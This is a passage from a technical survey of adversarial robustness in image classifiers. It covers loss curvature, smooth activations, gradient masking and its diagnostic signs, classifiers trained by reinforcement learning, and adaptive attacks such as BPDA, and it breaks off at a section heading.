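Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, continuing up to 50 directions. On the network with ordinary training, each of the first ten directions led to a wrong answer within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for all 100 images. On a network with adversarial training at that budget, the first direction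 did so for 28 images, the second for 7 and the tenth for 4. These counts are converted from the paper's accuracy figures.

Adversarial training therefore leaves the attacker fewer directions as well as fewer vulnerable images. Some directions still work, though. At a distance of 2, the first direction worked for 97 images and the tenth for 81. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the boundary near adversarial inputs flatter. Their measure of boundary curvature divides by the length of the gradient, so the flattening can't be a side effect of smaller scores.

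Extra steps also bring little against other robust networks. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network with PGD. Its accuracy fell from 48.7 percent after 5 steps to 43.7 after 10, 42.7 after 50 and 42.3 after 200. Five steps were too few for a reliable measurement, but the last 190 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The advantage of few steps depends on the kind of budget. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks that can change only 20 pixels of a small picture, but by any amount. Networks trained against a one-step version of the attack had a robust accuracy of 0.0 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for networks trained against a 20-step version. The single step chose the wrong pixels, and scaling its change up or down did not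 help. Even if only one colour value in each of the 20 pixels changes by its full range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 4.5, whereas a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 1.7. The gradient may be useless over the longer distance even if it is reliable over the shorter one.

### Penalising curvature or slope directly

Lower curvature could be a cause of the robustness or just a by-product of adversarial training. To find out which, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial inputs. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds a penalty to the training loss ℓ:

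$$\big\|\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2$$

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and h is a short distance. The penalty is large when the gradient changes along the direction in which an attacker would move. It takes two backward passes to compute, compared with about ten for a strong training attack. The next table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with the attacks at 8/255:

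| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD with 20 steps | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD with 20 steps | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

CURE achieved 83 to 90 percent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The gain was probably real, because PGD with 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1 percent, and a search without gradients lowered it less. These tests came before AutoAttack, which might have lowered the figures further.

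The experiment is weaker evidence that curvature rather than slope was responsible. If training halves every gradient, the CURE penalty falls to a quarter of its value even though the normalised curvature stays the same. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its gradients as well as by lowering its normalised curvature.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, took the opposite approach and penalised only the slope. They trained Swin Transformers, a modern kind of image classifier, on ImageNet, and added the ℓ1 norm of the loss's input gradient to the training loss. They computed this penalty only on unaltered images. After training, they measured slope and curvature separately. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

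| Training | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Slope of the loss | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 28.7 | about 10^6 | about 10^4 |
| Slope penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.12 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The penalty on slope lowered the curvature as much as adversarial training did, so slope and curvature are hard to separate in practice. A lower slope alone would lengthen the attacker's route and increase the number of steps, since the estimate above is proportional to β/g². In these networks g² fell about 9,000-fold, but the Hessian norm fell about a millionfold, so the estimated number of steps fell. The averages for the ordinary network are very rough, because their standard deviations are several times as large.

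For the robust networks, a normalised curvature of about 2 means that, in the worst case, the gradient could change by its full length within half a unit of distance. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6. The one-step guarantee therefore covers only a small part of the budget, even on the networks where few steps are enough in practice. The bound allows for the most sharply curved direction at every point, but the attacker's path seldom follows that direction throughout.

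The network with the slope penalty was less robust than the adversarially trained one, even though both had the same slope and curvature at the original images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalized network's slope and curvature rose faster along the direction of attack. The gap in robust accuracy also grew with the attack budget, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. Curvature would produce this pattern, because its effect on the margin grows with the square of the distance. But the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, which may have put it at a disadvantage at the smaller budgets.

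Adversarial training also takes less computation when the network is closer to linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes a penalty on departures from linearity that lets the trainer use fewer gradient steps to generate each training input. Training was five times as fast as regular adversarial training. An attacker would save computation on such a network for the same reason.

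### Smooth activations help the defender

The slope penalty failed on networks with ReLUs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with it and reached a robust accuracy of only 6.82 percent, but replacing the ReLUs with GELUs raised this to 30.00 percent. The GELU is one of several smooth versions of the ReLU, with a slope that rises gradually from about 0 to about 1. Training can reduce a penalty on the gradient only if the gradient responds predictably to changes in the weights, which it doesn't if it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

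Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find an adversarial input and then to update the weights. Xie and colleagues tested the two uses separately on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which they trained with one-step attacks at 4/255. They kept the ReLU in the forward pass and replaced its derivative in the backward pass with the derivative of a smooth approximation:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad \alpha=10$$

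This function, parametric softplus, has slope 1/(1 + e^(−αx)). The network computed the same function as before, and only the gradients used in training changed. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack.

| Smooth derivative used for | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Finding training attacks | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
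| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better gradients made the training attacks stronger, and they can help an outside attacker in the same way. On an ordinary ReLU network, a one-step attack lowered accuracy to 16.9 percent with ReLU's true derivative and to 12.9 percent with a smooth derivative in its place. On an adversarially trained network, the difference was only 0.7 points. In training, however, using better gradients for the weight updates improved robustness nearly twice as much as using them for the attacks.

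When Xie and colleagues also used the smooth function in the forward pass, robust accuracy rose to 38.7 percent. The best of the smooth activations, the SiLU, reached 42.3 percent. It multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Smooth activations also respond to negative inputs, which could have explained the gain, so they designed a smooth activation that is zero for all negative inputs. It reached 40.3 percent. They also tested an activation that is smooth at only one value of an adjustable setting, and moving the setting away from that value lowered robust accuracy by up to 7.9 points. A variant that is smooth at every value of the setting lost at most 0.5 points.

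More computation did not have the same effect. Using two attack steps per training input instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points with the ReLU, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

### How much curvature an activation should have

An activation can be smooth and still bend sharply. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank activations by their greatest second derivative, which is 0.5 for the SiLU. For a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the sum of a_ℓψ(w_ℓ·x) over the hidden units, the link to curvature in the input is explicit:

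$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=\sum_\ell a_\ell\,\psi''(w_\ell\cdot x)\,w_\ell w_\ell^{\top}$$

A larger second derivative ψ″ of the activation allows a larger Hessian. The Hessian also depends on the weights. Doubling a unit's input weights quadruples the coefficient of its term in the Hessian, so training can partly offset the effect of the activation. Singla and colleagues still found that the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian was larger for activations with higher curvature in adversarially trained ResNet-18s.

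Low curvature greatly reduced overfitting but had little effect on robustness to attacks on new images. After ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, networks with ReLUs had a robust accuracy of 82.46 percent on the training images and 49.25 percent on the test images. With SiLUs, the figures were 56.15 and 48.91 percent. The gap shrank from 33 points to 7 almost entirely because the network did worse on the training images. The activation function did not have to be smooth to shrink the gap. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 instead of zero for negative inputs has a kink but bends less in total than a ReLU, and its gap was only 4 points.

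Singla and colleagues also varied the curvature within one family of activation functions, x/(1 + e^(−βx)), where β is now a setting of the activation and the greatest second derivative is β/2. Across the five activations they tested, final robust accuracy on the test images rose steadily with curvature, from 45.24 percent at a greatest second derivative of 0.25 to 50.63 percent at 5.

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) extended the range of maximum second derivatives to 50, using three families of activations. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the maximum was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side of that range. The pattern was similar for two network sizes, three forms of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the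 best activation reached 54.79 percent, compared with 51.37 for ReLU and 51.69 for GELU.

Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. The broad peak is more credible because it recurs across their experiments and includes the best setting from Singla and colleagues. The greatest second derivative doesn't determine robustness by itself. In the same comparison, the ELU activation had a value of 1.0 and reached 43.11 percent, well below the SiLU with a value of 0.5.

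The SiLU results also depend on the images. The table compares robust accuracy, in percent, for networks that differ only in their activation function. The studies tested with different attacks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Images | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet | 33.0 | 42.3 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet | 31.60 | 33.40 |
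| Singla and colleagues, best saved weights | CIFAR-10 | 51.06 | 49.41 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 51.37 | 48.08 |

The SiLU helped in both ImageNet studies and hurt in both CIFAR-10 studies. Xie and colleagues also found it harmful on CIFAR-10, where it raised the error on the training images by 4.1 points. They suspected that the training settings were the cause, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to these. On ImageNet, the 9.3-point gain came from training with one-step attacks, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used three steps and gained 1.8 points. Smooth gradients may matter most when the training attack is weak, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

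### Curvature in the weights

Yu and colleagues explain their peak by a different kind of curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights change. They report that this curvature is lowest for activations with a greatest second derivative between 4 and 10. Earlier work had linked low curvature of this kind to better performance on new data. But an attacker searches over changes to the image while the weights stay fixed. Yu and colleagues also measured the curvature on networks with ordinary training, whereas the robustness results come from adversarially trained ones.

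Adversarial training flattens the loss as a function of the image, but it can sharpen the loss as a function of the weights. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found that training with larger adversarial budgets leads to sharper minima in the weights. This happens partly because a tiny change in the weights can make the worst adversarial input jump, and the gradient for the weights then jumps with it. This makes training harder, but it doesn't make the finished network harder to search.

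Curvature in the weights and curvature in the input may still be connected. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that controlling curvature in the weights does not obviously make input gradients stable, but proves that under certain assumptions ordinary stochastic gradient descent limits both. However, if lower input curvature caused the peak, robustness should have fallen as Singla and colleagues made their activations more sharply curved, but it rose up to a second derivative of 5. The best range for activations therefore probably reflects how well such networks learn, and is weak evidence about how many steps an attacker needs.

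## Recognising gradients that mislead the search

High curvature makes a gradient less reliable further from the input where it was computed, but some networks have gradients that are of little use even close to that input. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial inputs still exist, so a gradient search that misses them makes the network look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They call gradients obfuscated when the defence's design causes the masking. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

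### Missing, random and vanishing gradients

A gradient can be missing because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. A small change to a pixel of 106 has no effect, since 105, 106 and 107 all become 96. The derivative is zero, and so is the whole input gradient, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the pixel to 114, which becomes 128. About half of all pixel values are close enough to a rounding boundary for this, and the rounding enlarges each of these changes from at most 8 to 32.

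Quantised networks round in a similar way because they store weights and intermediate values at low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that their zero gradients give a false sense of security. Spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, have a related problem. Training replaces the derivative of the pulse with a smooth substitute, but many components of the resulting gradient can still be zero. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) describes undefended spiking networks that withstood attacks about as well as several published defences, and attributes this to sparse gradients that hinder the search.

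Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered, a term that includes gradients that exist but are wrong. Some recent defences clean each image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists these defences among the current sources of incorrect gradients.

Defences that add random noise to the image or the network produce a different gradient each time it is computed. If the noise in the gradient is five times as long as the true gradient and points in a random direction, the cosine between the computed gradient and the true one is about 0.2. Averaging 25 such gradients cuts the noise to a fifth of its length and raises the cosine to about 0.7, so the true gradient can still be estimated, but this takes 25 times as many passes.

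Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. If each round halves the gradient, 200 rounds leave about 10^−60 of it, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Doubling it each round would instead make it too large to store.

### Masking in networks without a defence

Very confident networks can mask their gradients by accident. Croce and Hein split the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, given earlier, into one term for the correct class and one for the others:

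$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

Suppose the score for "cat" is 20 points above the score for "dog" and further still above the other classes. The probability of "dog" is then about 2 × 10^−9. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, and both the loss and the first term of the gradient become zero. The remaining term still points towards a higher dog score, but it does not include the cat score, which the attacker also needs to lower. Once the lead exceeds about 104 points, the whole gradient is zero, as in the earlier example of scores 100 times as large.

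Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in many networks with ordinary training. To fix it, they computed the loss for the second most likely class instead of the correct one, which makes the loss large again. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255, before and after the change. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

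| Network and images | FGSM | FGSM, changed loss | PGD | PGD, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.10 |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.02 | 0.40 |

For PGD, the extra attempts do not explain the improvement, because Lee and Chandrakasan gave the original attack an equal number of random starts. They also found a smaller error from units that switch during the attack. In one network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73 percent of the ReLUs and changed which input was largest in 20.60 percent of the max-pooling units, which pass on only that input. Correcting for this usually lowered accuracy by about a point, but it lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM by ten points.

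Some training settings slow the search for adversarial inputs without making the network robust. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet with an excessive penalty on large weights. Five steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 7.11 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1 percent. An evaluator who stopped at five steps would have wrongly concluded that the penalty made the network more robust.

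Adversarial training can produce gradient masking by chance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its outputs on the original and the attacked image differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. Ten-step PGD left one network with 24.41 percent accuracy and another with 28.72 percent, so the second looked better. AutoAttack left the first with 20.27 percent and the second with 10.42 percent. Most of that difference came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

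Masking became much less common as the weight of the penalty, β, increased. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if the network's accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At their default learning rate, this happened in all 30 runs with β = 1, in 17 of 30 with β = 3 and in 1 of 30 with β = 6. Some networks recovered later in training without intervention.

### The usual symptoms

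Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial inputs where a gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

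Each sign compares a search with one that should do at least as well. For instance, a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, and a larger perturbation budget permits every change that a smaller one does. If the search that should do at least as well finds fewer adversarial inputs, it has missed some that exist.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of these comparisons on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy in percent. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The last column gives the average cosine between PGD's successive changes to the image.

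| Training | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Against PGD at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.59 |
| Against FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 0.30 |
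| Ordinary, with clipped weight updates | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, shows two of the signs. Doubling the budget lowers its accuracy by only 3.5 points, and an unlimited attack still fails on 4 percent of the images. AutoAttack finds adversarial inputs for almost half the images on which PGD failed. The network trained against FGSM has the pattern of catastrophic overfitting, so its gradients mislead only single-step attacks.

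These comparisons can miss masking, as the network with clipped weight updates shows. On that network, PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, a larger budget raises the success rate, and an unlimited attack always succeeds. Yet AutoAttack finds an adversarial input for every image, including the 11.5 percent on which PGD failed.

Gomes proposed the cosine as a test that needs less computation, reasoning that useful gradients should keep pointing in roughly the same direction. The cosine separates the masked networks from the robust ones fairly well. But the network with ordinary training has the lowest cosine in the table, and PGD succeeds against it on every image. A low cosine shows that the search keeps changing direction, but the search may still succeed.

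Li and colleagues used a different measurement, taken at the image x_k where an attack stops:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;(x+\delta-x_k)\cdot\nabla_x L(x_k)$$

This is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at x_k predicts within the budget. It is zero if no small permitted move from x_k would increase the loss. In the masked runs it rose sharply, in some cases while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

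The signs can also appear in networks that are robust. Croce and Hein tested nine defended digit classifiers, and on every one, Square Attack matched or beat all three gradient attacks. On one classifier, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 93.97 percent, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 94.88 percent. A certificate proves that, for this classifier, at least 93.32 percent of the test images have no adversarial input within the budget. The gradient attack missed a few adversarial inputs, but nearly all the robustness it measured was real.

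Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, describe a stronger attack that lowered accuracy less than a weaker one for a reason other than misleading gradients. They attacked a spiking network that finds and labels objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy from 0.528 to 0.042 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while 100 steps of Auto-PGD cut it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative, partly because adversarial inputs transferred from other networks had little effect. Both attacks were designed to lower the network's total confidence in its detections rather than its accuracy, and Auto-PGD did this better, removing 89 percent of the detections against 29 percent for PGD.

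### Passing the checklist proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but designers of new defences began to use it as a test to pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of the noise during training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

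Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At 4/255, ten-step PGD left 50.94 percent accuracy without the noise and 60.60 percent with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50 percent. The noise had therefore made the network less robust, even though it raised accuracy against PGD without averaging. The same happened with every variant they tested, at both 2/255 and 4/255, and in a second type of network.

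The checklist probably didn't detect this because it compares attacks. Noise weakens one-step, many-step and black-box attacks, so the stronger attack can still succeed more often. Noise may also have weakened the attacks used in training, which would explain why the noisy network was more accurate on unaltered images (82.02 percent against 78.12 percent).

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but concede that even this may miss some cases. Checks of the older kind are still used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that a new defence does not rely on obfuscation because its lead over the baseline stays constant as the attack gets stronger. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on which attacks the designers chose. *Auto-ART* reports that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic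 and random defences, let alone systems that combine images with text.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Most of these problems appear together in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), which trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Here the action is to name a class, and the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. Half the time the program picks one of the ten classes at random, and otherwise it draws one according to the network's probabilities.

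This method resembles ordinary training. The loss is the usual cross-entropy when the program outputs the correct class, and zero otherwise. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the program outputs that class with probability 0.05 + 0.5p. On average, each update is therefore an ordinary update with every image weighted by that probability, which lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The updates are much noisier, and Zou and colleagues trained these networks for 2,000 epochs instead of 100.

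They tested four versions of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the transfer columns, they computed adversarial inputs on another network of the same design, without using the target's gradients. Those columns also include an ordinary network attacked with inputs computed on itself.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Transfer from ordinary | Transfer from ordinary + adversarial | AutoAttack |
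|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.74 | 5.00 | 5.81 | 7.18 | 11.60 |
| Ordinary + adversarial | 90.11 | 4.96 | 9.53 | 5.74 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement | 88.50 | 55.77 | 8.29 | 7.92 | 11.96 |
| Reinforcement + adversarial | 87.63 | 48.63 | 30.88 | 22.56 | 32.41 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, from 5 to 56 percent. But a black-box attack was far more effective, as adversarial inputs generated on an ordinary network reduced accuracy to 8.29 percent. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training leaves the adversarial inputs in place and only makes them harder to find with gradients. On one graphics processor, the protected network took about 300 minutes to train and the ordinary one about 20, so in this setting an attacker could get around the defence with about a fifteenth of the training time.

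AutoAttack gave similar results. Its first component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, left the network from reinforcement learning with 16.71 percent accuracy and the ordinary one with 15.42 percent. Zou and colleagues also list 11.96 and 11.60 percent under Square Attack. These are probably the accuracies left after all four attacks were run in sequence, because the figures never rise from one attack to the next and those for the second and third attacks are identical in every row. The effect of Square Attack alone is therefore unknown. On both networks, it seems to have added only about 2 percent of the test images to those that the gradient attacks had already broken.

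### The budgets behind the figures

The attacks did not all have the same budget. PGD and the transfer attack had an ℓ2 budget of 7, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 and enough to change every pixel value by 32/255 if spread evenly over the picture. A single PGD step of 0.3 was more than half the usual budget. Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, and elsewhere they describe Square Attack as an ℓ∞ attack.

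The results suggest that AutoAttack ran with an ℓ∞ budget of about 7/255 or 8/255. Its first component left all four networks with accuracies within 2.3 points of those under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. Under an ℓ2 budget of 7, the ordinary network would almost certainly have lost nearly all its accuracy. The two tests may also have used different networks, since the ordinary network with adversarial training classifies 90.11 percent of unaltered images correctly in the PGD test and 87.03 percent in the AutoAttack test.

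If this reading is right, AutoAttack was more effective than PGD against the two networks trained by reinforcement learning, even with a much smaller perturbation budget. A change of 7/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of only 1.5.

Results at other budgets show the failure of ℓ2 PGD even more clearly. If no input value changes by more than 16/255, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48, so an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 allows every such change. The table compares budgets in this way for the network trained by reinforcement learning.

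| ℓ∞ budget | Greatest ℓ2 length | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD (%) | Larger ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 71.88 | 0.5 | 71.17 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.28 | 1.0 | 70.11 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.76 | 2.0 | 69.05 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.18 | 3.5 | 65.52 |

In the last row, the ℓ∞ search found adversarial inputs for all but 4.18 percent of the images. These inputs all lie within the ℓ2 budget, yet the ℓ2 search found none for 65.52 percent of the images. If both tests used the same network, its true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7 is therefore at most 4.18 percent, not 55.77 percent.

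The ℓ2 search was weak on ordinary networks as well. At a budget of 7, it left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46.08 percent accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of that design, but a failing search is the more likely explanation, because in Gomes's tests PGD at 8/255, a far smaller change, reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to zero.

### What the gradients looked like

Zou and colleagues recorded the gradients at each PGD step. On the ordinary network, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8, so the search kept moving in roughly the same direction. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. That network's gradients were also smaller during the attack, about 0.1 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, although the two networks had similar averages on unaltered images (1.95 and 2.16).

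They argue that the two effects together make PGD fail, and they prove an upper limit on how much the loss can rise:

$$L(x_T)-L(x_0)\;\le\;\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|_2+\frac{\beta\alpha^2T}{2}$$

Here α is the step size, g_t the gradient at step t, T the number of steps and β a bound on the curvature of the loss. With 250 steps of size 0.3 and gradients of length 0.1, the first term alone allows the loss to rise by 7.5. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth. Short gradients therefore don't explain the failure by themselves. They also don't shorten the steps, since ℓ2 PGD rescales every gradient to the same length.

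The change of direction is a more likely explanation. If the correlation between consecutive steps is −0.2 and shrinks geometrically for steps further apart, 250 steps of 0.3 carry the image about 3.9 from its starting point. Nearly every image has adversarial inputs within that distance, so the search travels far enough but in poor directions. Steps that are too long could also cause such reversals, and Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps, did much better.

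Zou and colleagues used PGD from the CleverHans library, which may have made the problem worse. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that PGD in CleverHans and three other libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one was adversarial. If the version used in 2026 still did this, a search that kept reversing could find an adversarial input but return a later image that was not adversarial.

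### The case for adding adversarial training

Zou and colleagues recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. They say adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, while reinforcement learning makes the remaining adversarial inputs harder to find. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 32.41 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55 percent for adversarial training alone. It also did much better against transferred inputs.

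Part of the combined network's apparent robustness still comes from gradient masking. PGD left it with 48.63 percent accuracy, more than twice the 22.56 percent that remained after a transfer attack with the same budget. Its lead of about 13 points under AutoAttack is harder to dismiss, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The combined network trained for 20 times as many epochs, and Zou and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary network trained for as long. Their adversarial training was also mild, using FGSM at only 3/255, so longer training could have helped.

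The lead shrinks to about one percentage point on harder tasks. Under AutoAttack, the combination kept 15.14 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 13.95 percent for adversarial training alone, and 8.94 percent against 8.08 percent on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Zou and colleagues suggest that tuning the training for each dataset might restore the larger lead. They leave to future work any tests with attacks designed for their networks, so the true accuracies may be lower.

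## Attacking a defended network, and the labour it takes

In the published tests, the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning faced only standard attacks. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, a search designed for one particular defence. In Athalye and colleagues' definition, the designers first specify the defence completely, and the attacker then uses everything about it, within the limits under which the designers claim robustness. If the designers change the defence in response, the attacker can adapt to the new version. When a defence makes the gradient misleading, the attacker usually starts by finding the part responsible and working around it.

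### A stand-in on the backward pass

Take again the defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, and suppose that the margin depends on two pixels, whose rounded values are r₁ and r₂:

$$m=\frac{r_2-r_1}{32}-1$$

If the pixels are 106 and 150, they round to 96 and 160 and the margin is 1. The true gradient is zero, as before. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding on the forward pass but ignore it on the backward pass. The resulting stand-in gradient is −1/32 for the first pixel and +1/32 for the second, so the attacker raises the first and lowers the second. A step of 4 gives 110 and 146, which still round to 96 and 160, so the margin stays at 1. The stand-in gradient still points the same way, so a second step gives 114 and 142. Both round to 128, and the margin drops to −1.

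They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a defence that cleans an image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f, and whose output is close to its input, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The program cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the uncleaned one. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps than usual.

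The stand-in should replace the cleaning step only on the backward pass. If it is also used on the forward pass, the attacker is searching the network without its defence. In the example, the undefended network would receive 106 and 150 and have a margin of 0.375. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes did not work at all against PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence described earlier, and worked far less well against the thermometer encoding defence.

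Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of switches. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The attack can't treat this step as if it did nothing, because the step turns one number into ten. The stand-in replaces each switch with a ramp that is zero up to the threshold and then rises in proportion to the pixel value. At 0.66 the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0. This is crude, because the stand-in gradient ignores the seventh switch even though it would turn on if the pixel rose by 0.05.

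The ramps were still good enough to defeat thermometer encoding, cutting its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent with perturbations of about 8/255 and to 1 percent with perturbations half that size. Its designers' own search had left accuracy at 50 percent at the larger size. A version with adversarial training fell from 80 to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The likely reason is that the designers trained this version against their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a better one.

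### Averaging over a defence's random choices

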